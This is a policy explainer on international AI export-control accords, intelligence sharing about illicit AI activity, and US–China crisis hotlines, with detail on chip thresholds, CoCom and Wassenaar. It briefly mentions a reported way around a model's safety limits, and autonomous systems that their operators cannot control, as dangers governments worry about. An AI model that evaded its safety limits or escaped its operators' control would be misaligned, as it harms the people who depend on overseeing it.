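# International AI export-control accords, intelligence sharing on illicit AI activity, and crisis hotlines between governments

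## What the three instruments are and whom each one binds

Governments have three main instruments for managing advanced artificial intelligence across borders, and all three predate it. An export-control accord is an agreement among states about which AI technology their companies may sell abroad, and to whom. Intelligence sharing means that governments tell one another what they know about illicit AI activity: chip smuggling, the theft or unauthorised copying of models, and criminal or hostile use of AI. A hotline is a standing direct line between governments for use in crises. Washington and Moscow opened the best-known one in 1963, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Much of the difficulty of using the three instruments together comes from differences in who has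 to agree to them.

### One stolen model

Suppose a criminal group breaks into an AI company and copies a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). A group with a copy of such a model would have a very good tool for breaking into other people's systems.

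The gang steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model, and the developer can no longer see what they do with it or cut them off. Some developers choose to let anyone download a model's weights, which leaves nothing to steal. Such a model is called an open-weight model.

To use the weights, the gang also needs AI chips, which are processors built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre products. These chips provide compute, the amount of calculation used or available to train or run a model. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines compute more broadly to include the chips, software and data centres.) Governments can use export controls to limit who gets these chips. An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad, and a government that requires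 one for AI chips can refuse it when the buyer looks like a front for somebody else.

The gang may rent chips instead of buying them. Since November 2026 the United States has required a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries, as the law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But that test depends on where the customer or its parent company has its headquarters, so a gang that rents through a shell company in an unrestricted country could well pass it. The same rule removed an American export control on model weights, according to another law firm, Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The removal hardly matters in this case, because a thief would not apply for a licence. Export controls lower the odds that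 the gang finds enough hardware, and they probably limit it more the more it wants to do, because running one copy takes far less compute than running thousands or training the model further.

Finding the copy is a job for intelligence. The developer may know when the weights left its servers. A cloud company may have noticed a new customer with an odd payment history and a very large model. Police in a third country may already be watching the gang for other reasons. Each has information that means little alone, so somebody has to be willing to share theirs. California's law SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including the theft of model weights, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. But no American federal law specifically requires AI companies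 to tell the government about safety incidents, as Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, so Washington could learn of the theft late, or from a newspaper.

Suppose that before anyone finds the copy, the gang uses it to attack a hospital network in China. Investigators there discover that the model is American and have to judge whether an American agency sent it. Establishing who was behind an attack (attribution) can take longer than a government under pressure is willing to wait. If Washington tells Beijing over a hotline that thieves took the weights eleven days ago, and sends technical details that help identify the copy, the investigators have another explanation to consider before they decide. Such an attack is probably serious enough for a hotline. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the American broadcaster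 VOA that he expected the two governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage. His example was a hospital that has to close because an AI system has attacked its computers by accident. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The stolen model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the attack is deliberate but neither government intended it.

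An obvious weakness is that a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The call from Washington is useful only to the extent that Beijing can check it against other evidence, and much of that evidence is the kind rivals keep secret from each other.

### Friends against a rival, rivals against a shared danger

A criminal gang is an easy case in one respect, because no government wants to defend it. Diplomats would call it a non-state actor, which the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), on weapons of mass destruction, defines for its own purposes as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Most of the argument about AI chips, however, concerns China, and an agreement aimed at a state works quite differently from one aimed at a gang.

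The first instrument, the supplier regime, is a group of exporting states that agree to control the same goods. The members are friends, or at least share a worry about the same buyer. Each gives up some sales on the understanding that the others will too, and the buyer's consent is not sought. The American rule of November 2026 is not a regime, because one state made it alone, but it has a similar aim. Katten reports that, according to the Commerce Department, the rule's primary purpose is to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American-based compute in third countries. A country targeted by such a control has good reason to look for a way around it and none to help it succeed.

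A non-proliferation agreement includes the rivals as parties. Each accepts a limit on its own conduct because it fears some outcome more than it resents the limit. The clearest precedent for the gang case is *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which the Security Council adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state. The resolution requires all states to refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt and enforce laws against such attempts. Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France could each have vetoed it. According to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the five spent months on an American draft before they opened the debate to the Council's elected members or the public. Datan writes in *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005) that the text began as a primarily counter-proliferation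 initiative and became a more focused code of conduct on which the five could agree. It restricts what states let others acquire and does not require the five to give up any of their own weapons, which must have made agreement much easier.

In May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, seemed to propose a similar arrangement for AI models when he said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander). The GCSP article treats his remark as part of a wider convergence and lists four dangers that worry policymakers in very different political systems: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The list is plausible, but the evidence for it consists mostly of laws and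 guidance that governments adopted separately at home. A government that regulates a danger at home has not thereby agreed to any obligation that a rival could hold it to.

Countries can also face the same danger but bear unequal burdens in guarding against it. China's models are almost all open-source, as MacCarthy and Schonander observe, and anyone can download such a model and change it without the developer's knowledge. Taken literally, a promise to keep capable models away from non-state actors would forbid the release of their weights. American companies that sell access to closed models could comply fairly easily, but Chinese developers would have to abandon the way they have chosen to distribute their products at home and abroad. Resolution 1540 did not create this problem, because none of the five permanent members of the Security Council routinely gave away weapons designs.

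A hotline commits governments to much less than either sort of agreement, since they only have to answer. It is usually called a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's forces or technology. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, used the phrase for the American–Chinese talks on AI, which he thought could help both governments understand the risks, VOA reported. Because the commitment is so small, rivals can agree to a hotline when they can agree on hardly anything else, but it also guarantees little, since the official who answers may know nothing or may lie. A duty to notify would go further by requiring each side to report certain incidents unprompted, but the two governments would need a common threshold for which incidents count.

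Allies can share intelligence against a rival, as when they pool what they know about chip smuggling into China. Rivals can also share it against a common danger, as Beijing would if it warned Washington about a gang with a stolen AI model, but this is a good deal rarer.

### How export controls can damage the other two

A government under export controls has reason to question the motive behind a safety proposal from the government that imposed them. MacCarthy and Schonander expect that if American negotiators use risk talks to press China on open models, Beijing would see a backdoor way to restrain its competitiveness. They want the talks to exclude export controls, and they say the United States should not use the talks to pursue the same goal as those controls, which is to limit the capabilities of Chinese models.

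Export controls also give the other side something to hide. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a White House official accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and accessing them remotely through Thailand, after it released a model that almost matched the leading American ones. China's government has pushed back on the allegations, and Moonshot has not responded to them. If such a charge were true of any laboratory, and a model running on those chips caused a serious incident, an honest notification to Washington would have to either omit where the incident happened or reveal the smuggling. Washington could promise not to use notifications to enforce its chip controls, but Congress, where some members want much tougher controls, seems unlikely to welcome that.

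Intelligence can do similar harm when a government publishes it as an accusation. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, named four Chinese developers that they said had copied capabilities from American models through distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, without any transfer of weights. AP reported in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. A gang that steals weights is an enemy of both governments, but in this dispute one prospective partner in the safety talks was accusing the other's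 companies and, to some extent, its government.

So far the damage looks smaller than the language suggests. The two governments announced the incident channel less than three weeks after that advisory. In November the new American chip rule took effect the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier that week. Yet the Chinese account of the meeting still referred to greater cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times noted in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Both episodes support the view of McGuire, who wants tighter controls and holds that even escalating them would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". MacCarthy and Schonander quote that remark with approval.

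They are weak tests, however, because neither outcome required either government to give up much. One was an agreement to set something up and the other was a general pledge. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that a further understanding from Shenzhen, that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, appears in no written statement from the talks. Trust would matter more when one government had to tell the other something embarrassing. A May 2024 meeting on AI in Geneva was less encouraging. The Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch between the delegations. Two years of American chip controls probably also made the talks harder.

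American officials try to keep the subjects apart. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent left out chip controls when he raised the idea of an incident alert with Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Eight weeks later, according to Katten, the Commerce Department issued its new chip rule and said that Bessent's department, the Treasury, had written it with the National Security Council. The Treasury was therefore involved in both topics despite their separate agendas, and Chinese officials can see this in the Commerce Department's notices.

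### What exists in late 2026

Only national export controls are fully in force. Under the American controls, Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China may buy with a licence, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An AI-specific accord among exporting states and a protocol against non-state actors are still proposals. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to an incident channel, but as of 17 November they had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes for an international AI safety "pact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but few people know what form it would take, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων»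 για το AI*, Enikos's Greek account of Politico's reporting.

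## What an export-control accord would have to cover

An accord on AI exports would first need a list of controlled items. Exporting states could plausibly control any of the six things that go into building and using a frontier model: chip-making equipment, high-bandwidth memory, finished AI chips, remote access to those chips, model weights and technical know-how. The list roughly follows the supply chain, and the later items are harder to control. The largest machines for printing chips are the size of a bus, and their maker generally knows where they are. Model weights are harder to track because they are a file that can be copied.

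### Machines and memory

Five companies make most of the world's chip-making equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are in the United States, Tokyo Electron is in Japan and ASML is in the Netherlands. By value added, the United States accounted for 41 per cent of the market in 2024, and Europe and Japan for 24 per cent each, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The machines are the easiest items on the list to count because they sell in small numbers, travel as heavy freight and need spare parts and visiting engineers for years.

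A control list has to describe what a machine does, because a manufacturer could get around a list of model names by renaming its products. One entry in the US list covers dry-etching machines with gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least twenty separately controlled temperature elements (Federal Register, 2025). Partners would have to agree on definitions at that level of detail. Otherwise, a buyer could order from whichever country defined the controlled machines more loosely.

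An accord would also have to specify whether it bans exports by destination or by use. According to Chung's *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, current controls keep the most advanced immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, which print circuits on silicon with light, out of China. Chinese buyers may import older ones if they do not use them to make chips of the 14-nanometre generation or better, but some industry experts say these machines can produce Huawei's Ascend AI chips at 7 nanometres. Chung, a former American intelligence officer, wants a country-wide ban on every such machine capable of production below 20 nanometres. That seems the better rule for an accord, since customs officers can check where a machine is going more easily than anyone outside the factory can check what it prints. Manufacturers would, however, lose sales of machines that would have made ordinary chips.

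High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it. The United States first controlled its export in December 2024, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. The control applies to stacks whose bandwidth in gigabytes per second, divided by their area in square millimetres, is above 2. A 100-square-millimetre stack that moves 800 gigabytes a second has a ratio of 8. The bureau's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* allows companies from the United States and certain partner countries to ship stacks with a ratio below 3.3 without a licence, on conditions.

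The memory stacks are small and numerous, but so few companies make them that partners to an accord could ask each one to report its sales by customer. Packaging is a bigger problem, because once memory is mounted on the same package as a processor, the American memory control no longer applies if the package's "dominant function" is processing. Only the test for chips then applies. Partners would need to interpret "dominant function" the same way, or exporters would ship memory through the country with the loosest interpretation.

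### How a chip threshold works

According to the American Action Forum, chips from American companies made up 96 per cent of the world's AI compute capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 per cent, Google at 18 and Amazon at 11. Contract manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, make the chips. They can be counted individually, but they are small and usually cross borders inside servers that another company assembled in another country. A common rule therefore has to specify which chips it covers and continue to apply after they are built into other products.

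The American rule uses two measures:

Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, because a chip can do more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. In the Federal Register's example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts.

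A data-centre chip falls in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The law firms' summaries of the November 2026 rule mention no change to these thresholds.

Nvidia's data sheet for the H200, for example, lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The rule excludes sparsity, which halves the rate to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the upper threshold. The die is about 814 square millimetres, so the density is 19.4.

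Nvidia designed the H20, from the same generation, for the Chinese market. Its reported rate is 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, a little over one per cent below the lower tier's 2,400. With the same die area, its density is 2.9, also below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore falls outside both tiers. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimates that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200 and notes that it used to be the upper limit of what Chinese companies could legally buy. Any fixed threshold encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it, and doing so breaks no rule.

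The performance density limit closes another loophole. If the rule limited only TPP, a company could sell several small chips, each below the threshold, for the buyer to connect. The 2022 rule addressed this by testing how fast a chip could exchange data with others, but a designer could slow the connections without reducing the chip's computing speed. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the bureau replaced that test with performance density in October 2023. Designers can also lower a chip's density by making it larger. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 and an area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 3.8 and is controlled, but at 750 square millimetres its density falls to 3.1 and it is not. However, designers have to pay for the extra silicon, and buyers have to house and power more chips for the same work.

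TPP also doesn't measure memory, which often matters more than arithmetic when a company runs a finished model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a memory test for sales to China. Officials used to presume they would refuse applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, but now review them case by case. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Whether an exporter needs a licence in the first place depends partly on the separate TPP threshold of 4,800.

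All of this depends on someone reporting the specifications truthfully. Chung cites a compliance failure at TSMC that gave Huawei millions of advanced chips. Under the January 2025 text, a factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre product unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for it, or the factory or an approved packaging company confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory can estimate that number from the die's area and its own manufacturing process, without relying on the customer. An accord could use the same check. The factories would also be a good place to count these chips, since so few can make them.

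### Renting the chips

A customer that rents computing power never receives the chip, so nothing passes through customs. The provider can meter the customer's use for billing and can cut the customer off, which an exporter cannot do with a chip it has sold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. While that seemed to be the law, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

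The November 2026 rule applies when an exporter knows that a data centre will supply companies from restricted countries with more than 12 million TPP in total. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H200s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports a similar TechCrunch calculation of 750. Data centres that operate as one pooled resource count together, but two unconnected centres that each rented 700 H200s to these companies would both fall below the threshold.

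The obvious way to evade a compute threshold is to split the work. Members of Tang and Tran's working group pointed out that if a customer could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. Providers would then have to compare payment details, identities and working patterns across many accounts, most of them belonging to researchers and ordinary businesses. Some members thought a well-chosen threshold could still exclude routine users, because training a frontier model takes orders of magnitude more compute than they use.

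The wording of an accord matters as much as the number. The November rule covers compute provided "to or for" a restricted company. Holland & Knight report that this includes renting to an unrestricted customer that trains models for a Chinese one, so exporters have to ask whom their customers are working for. The bureau also maintains that an older rule with similar wording already covered cases where a restricted company was the main remote user, though many companies had read it differently. One government and its own industry disagreed for three years about what "for" meant, so an accord among a dozen governments should define it in the text. Some governments would also need new legislation, because an export law written for goods, software and technology may not cover services.

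### Weights and know-how

Counting copies of model weights is close to hopeless, because the developer can make another in minutes and send it over an ordinary connection, and a copy looks the same as the original. The American control that the November rule removed was introduced in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It covered the weights of certain advanced closed models but not open-weight models. That exclusion was probably unavoidable, since no exporter is left to apply for a licence after publication, but it means the control loses its purpose whenever somebody publishes a comparable model.

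Governments can instead control who uses a model. The American Action Forum reports that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities and a reported way around their safety limits. A common rule could combine both approaches by requiring a licence to deliberately send closed weights abroad, minimum security against theft, and checks on foreign customers of the most capable models. It would not stop a company outside the accord from giving its model away.

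Know-how is even harder to control because it crosses borders in emails, job offers and conversations. It includes process recipes, chip designs, training methods and the experience of the people who use them. American controls cover some of it through separate entries for software and technology tied to the listed machines and chips. They also restrict how Americans may help a Chinese factory get certain foreign-made machines that are otherwise outside American jurisdiction. An accord could copy both controls but limit them to unpublished instructions and hands-on help. Extending them to published AI research would be a mistake because it would burden every university in the member states and stop very little.

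### The clauses around the list

Members with identical lists can still undercut one another if one grants licences that another refuses, so they need common licensing criteria. The January 2026 rule for China contains several that an accord could borrow. The buyer must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, the exporter must name remote users from restricted countries, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Sales of a product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. This cap is the hardest condition to share because it protects American customers' place in the queue for chips, and partners would presumably want a cap based on sales across all the members. Some researchers cited by Tang and Tran estimate that the cap would still allow sales of just under a million H200s. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can audit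 the conditions once the chips are in China.

Re-export rules govern what happens when the first buyer resells the chip. Under American law, a foreign-made AI chip that is subject to the export rules remains so after someone builds it into a foreign server. Since November 2026, if a data centre with exempt customers starts renting above the threshold to restricted ones, its owner or operator needs a licence for chips it already has. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes monthly reports for certain sales to American-owned companies in five countries, listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. This would work quite well as a common form. Under an accord, each member would enforce the duty on its own territory, and the original exporter's government would have to consent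 to a resale.

A catch-all covers unlisted items that are going to a dangerous use. For example, an exporter who knows, or hears from its government, that a buyer intends to use a chip to develop weapons of mass destruction must apply for a licence, whatever the chip's performance. A catch-all is the remedy for products like Nvidia's H20, a chip that fell below the published control thresholds. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that Washington had told it to get a licence to sell the H20 to China. Partners would need to agree on the dangerous uses in advance, because vague terms would let any member block a rival company's sale on the pretext of security.

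Suppose a reseller applies to buy 5,000 chips and the government refuses. The reseller is ordering more than its size would justify, paying above the market price and giving a freight forwarder's address as the final destination, all of which an American vetting form covers. It can still apply to another government. Under a notice-of-refusal rule, the refusing government tells its partners the buyer, the item, the quantity and the general reason, ideally within days, so that they know about the refusal if the reseller applies to them. A no-undercut promise goes further and commits the partners not to approve essentially the same sale for a fixed period without consulting the government that refused. Older supplier regimes have used both devices.

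A notice that a government has refused a sale may reveal how it learned of the problem, and a refused reseller can apply again under another name for a slightly different chip. Companies will also suspect partner governments of refusing sales their own exporters never expected to win, in order to block competitors. Putting a time limit on refusals and requiring governments to give reasons would reduce that suspicion.

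Thresholds need a timetable for revision because technical progress can make them too strict or too loose. As ordinary chips improve, a fixed threshold starts to catch harmless products. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an existing regime for arms and dual-use goods, raised their limit for computers, probably for this reason, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*. As training methods improve, the compute allowed under the same threshold can do more harm. The American transistor limit for factories already rises on a schedule, to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory. An accord could set an annual review with a default change that takes effect unless members agree on another, because a rule that stays fixed until everybody agrees would favour whichever member sells the most.

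### Does efficiency defeat hardware controls?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls focus too much on chips. Developers now improve models through better algorithms and cheaper ways of running them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly competitive open-weight model at a much lower price than its American rivals, which the article attributes to better memory management and synthetic data. Small models are also spreading into uses that don't need the best hardware. The article concedes that the controls appear to limit the compute available to Chinese companies.

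That concession matters because efficiency helps whoever has chips. If a new method lets 1,000 chips do the work of 10,000, a company with 100,000 can adopt it too, at least once the method is public. Chung estimates that the United States has roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China, and a method that both sides use doesn't change that ratio. Running models at scale also takes hardware, since every extra copy occupies chips. Chinese demand also suggests that chips still matter. The million or so H200s in the estimate above would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, and Tang and Tran expect companies short of compute to press for access even while Beijing limits imports.

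The reply works if controls on chips are meant to preserve a lead or limit how many copies of a model a rival runs, which they can plausibly do. But they can't keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach for good, because the compute needed to reproduce it falls as methods improve, and nobody has to reproduce a model whose weights are free to download. A gang could run such a model on rented chips while staying far below the 12 million line. Neither Chatham House nor Chung estimates how long the delay lasts, which is the figure a government would most want before giving up the sales.

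Chatham House's proposal keeps chip controls and adds compute thresholds, checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud, and limits on what queries people may run and at what scale. Evading all of these would be much harder for an adversary than evading one. Enforcing them would also require more governments, since a cloud provider in a country that has not joined can sell access that member countries restrict.

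## Which countries would have to join, and what holds them together

A country outside an export-control accord can profit by selling what the members withhold, and members are tempted to do the same whenever a large order arrives. An AI accord therefore has to include the countries that could supply what it restricts, and each of them needs a reason to comply.

### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

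Suppose countries A and B are the only makers of a certain chip-making machine, and both would prefer to keep it from a rival power. If both withhold the machine, each gains security worth 4 points. If only one sells, it makes a profit worth 6 points and the other gets nothing, because it has lost the sale and the rival has the machine anyway. If both sell, they split the market and earn 3 points each.

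| | B withholds | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 6 |
| **A sells** | A 6, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

A does better by selling, whether B sells or withholds. It gets 6 instead of 4 if B withholds, and 3 instead of 0 if B sells. The same is true for B, so both sell and get 3 each, although each would have got 4 if both had withheld.

A powerful third country can change the result by fining whoever sells. If A trusts B to withhold, a fine of 2.5 is enough, because A then gets 3.5 from selling and 4 from withholding. If A expects B to sell, the same fine leaves A with 0.5 from selling and nothing from withholding, so the fine has to be above 3 to work regardless of what A expects. The third country could instead pay suppliers the same sums to withhold, but it would have to do so every year, whereas a threat that works costs it very little.

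Suppliers can also discipline each other if the choice comes up every year. Suppose B stops cooperating for good once it catches A selling. A gains 2 points in the year it cheats and loses 1 every year after. A will comply only if it values next year's points at two-thirds or more of this year's. If B needs two years to notice, that threshold rises to about 82 per cent, so slow detection makes the accord harder to sustain even among patient governments.

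If a third supplier stays out and sells freely, A and B in the example give up their profits and gain no security. For AI chips and the machines that make them, the list of necessary members is fairly short. The Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan control key chokepoints, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. With the United States, that makes six members. An accord that also covered rented compute would need the countries that host large data centres, and these are mostly different countries with different interests.

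Real suppliers are not quite so interchangeable, and switching delays buyers, but substitution does happen. The Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) says that allied companies are "backfilling" for American toolmakers whose sales to China the US has restricted. Ricketts is a sponsor of a bill on chip-making equipment and has every reason to stress this, but it is what we would expect from the payoffs.

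### CoCom and its successor

The closest precedent is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc between 1949 and 1994. It eventually had seventeen members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them. Delegates met in Paris and kept three lists, covering arms, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses. Changes to the lists and exceptions to them required unanimity, so one government could block another's sale.

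American aid helped hold the group together. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, while Western Europe still depended on that aid. Presidents granted exceptions, but the threat remained. The members agreed less about China. From 1952 they restricted more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain, which wanted the trade, dropped the extra controls in 1957. Most of the others followed, but the United States kept its own embargo.

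CoCom's most famous failure began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped large computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could shape submarine propellers very precisely, but the exporters' paperwork described them as simpler models that CoCom did not restrict. The main contract was worth about 17 million dollars. CoCom had no inspectors and learned of the sale only in late 1985, when a former employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to it. The public found out in 1987. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to track, although some analysts noted that the submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

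The United States then acted like the leader in the example, with Congress barring imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Japan raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five. The punishment worked largely because Japanese and Norwegian companies needed the American market, but it came years after the machines had reached Leningrad.

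CoCom's members dissolved it after the Cold War, and in 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement took over much of its work, with Russia as a member. Wassenaar now has 42 members. They agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses), but each government decides for itself which sales to license. A member that approves a sale of certain sensitive items that another member refused within the past three years must tell the others within sixty days. The others can only object afterwards, whereas CoCom's members could have vetoed the sale in advance.

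Wassenaar requires consensus to add an item to its lists. CSIS reports that members usually get one chance a year and that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions, by which time an AI chip can be two generations old. Russia, an adversary of most other members, can block any addition. CSIS considers consensus on geopolitically sensitive items unfeasible. Even without Russia, the arrangement could not target China under its founding document, which bars directing it against any state or group of states. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, is not a member.

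Some governments have responded with what CSIS calls "Wassenaar minus one", an informal effort to harmonise controls on items that the traditional regimes do not list. In *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022), Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, went further and proposed a new regime among close allies that produce critical technologies. Its members could control exports for strategic reasons unrelated to weapons of mass destruction, the main focus of most existing regimes. A small group of producers fits the problem much better than a group of 42 governments in which Russia has a veto, but its members would still need the legal power to carry out what they had agreed.

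### What allied governments can legally do

In October 2022 the United States unilaterally restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. One American official told Reuters that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The Netherlands and Japan joined under a reported three-way deal, using existing laws. The Dutch relied on an article of the EU's export-control regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security reasons. Japan used a 1949 foreign-trade act to require licences for 23 types of equipment. CSIS concludes from this that a lack of legal authority cannot fully explain why allies lag behind Washington.

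The allies' export-control powers are narrower than those of the United States. Every allied government that CSIS surveyed can add goods to a national list, but none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States controls items made abroad with American technology. EU countries cannot use export-control law to restrict sales to a named company and have to use sanctions instead. Japan has a list of restricted companies, but it covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The United States limits the help Americans can give Chinese chip factories on the theory that advanced chips could support weapons of mass destruction. The allies do not accept that theory, so a Dutch engineer may do work in China that an American may not. South Korea and Taiwan restrict some of this help through other laws.

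A simple list leaves loopholes. When Japan tightened licensing of several chemicals used in South Korea's chip industry in 2019, Japanese companies legally moved some production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, which largely defeated the purpose. Countries also differ in their licensing policies. The United States generally presumed it would refuse sales of controlled chips to China, while Japan in 2023 did not intend to apply such a presumption to its equipment.

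Another weakness was the delay between announcing the controls and enforcing them. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's rules took effect only in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies stockpiled in the meantime. China's imports of chip-making equipment rose from 2.9 billion dollars in June and July 2022 to 5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Future partners would do better to negotiate in private and publish their rules on the same day, although this is hard for democracies that consult their industries.

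Joining also hurts some countries more than others. Park (2026) notes in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared in 2023 that the restrictions would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Park argues that Washington has to acknowledge and offset such losses if it wants the cooperation to last.

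The United States has mostly used pressure instead. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip. CSIS reads the definition of American origin as broad enough to cover practically every chip in the world. Governments that adopt equivalent controls can win an exemption for their companies. South Korea had not adopted them, so its memory and equipment makers became subject to the American rule even for sales from South Korea. If the United States uses the rule often, foreign companies have a reason to design products without American parts.

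### Washington changes its mind

The Biden administration tried to extend this approach to finished AI chips in January 2025 with the diffusion rule, which required licences worldwide and sorted countries into groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and countries such as China could buy practically none. Several American partners, including Poland, Israel and Switzerland, were in the middle group. Rewarding trustworthy countries with better access was a sensible way to encourage cooperation, but Washington had assigned the groups by itself, and partners in the middle group felt demoted. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The formal repeal took another eighteen months.

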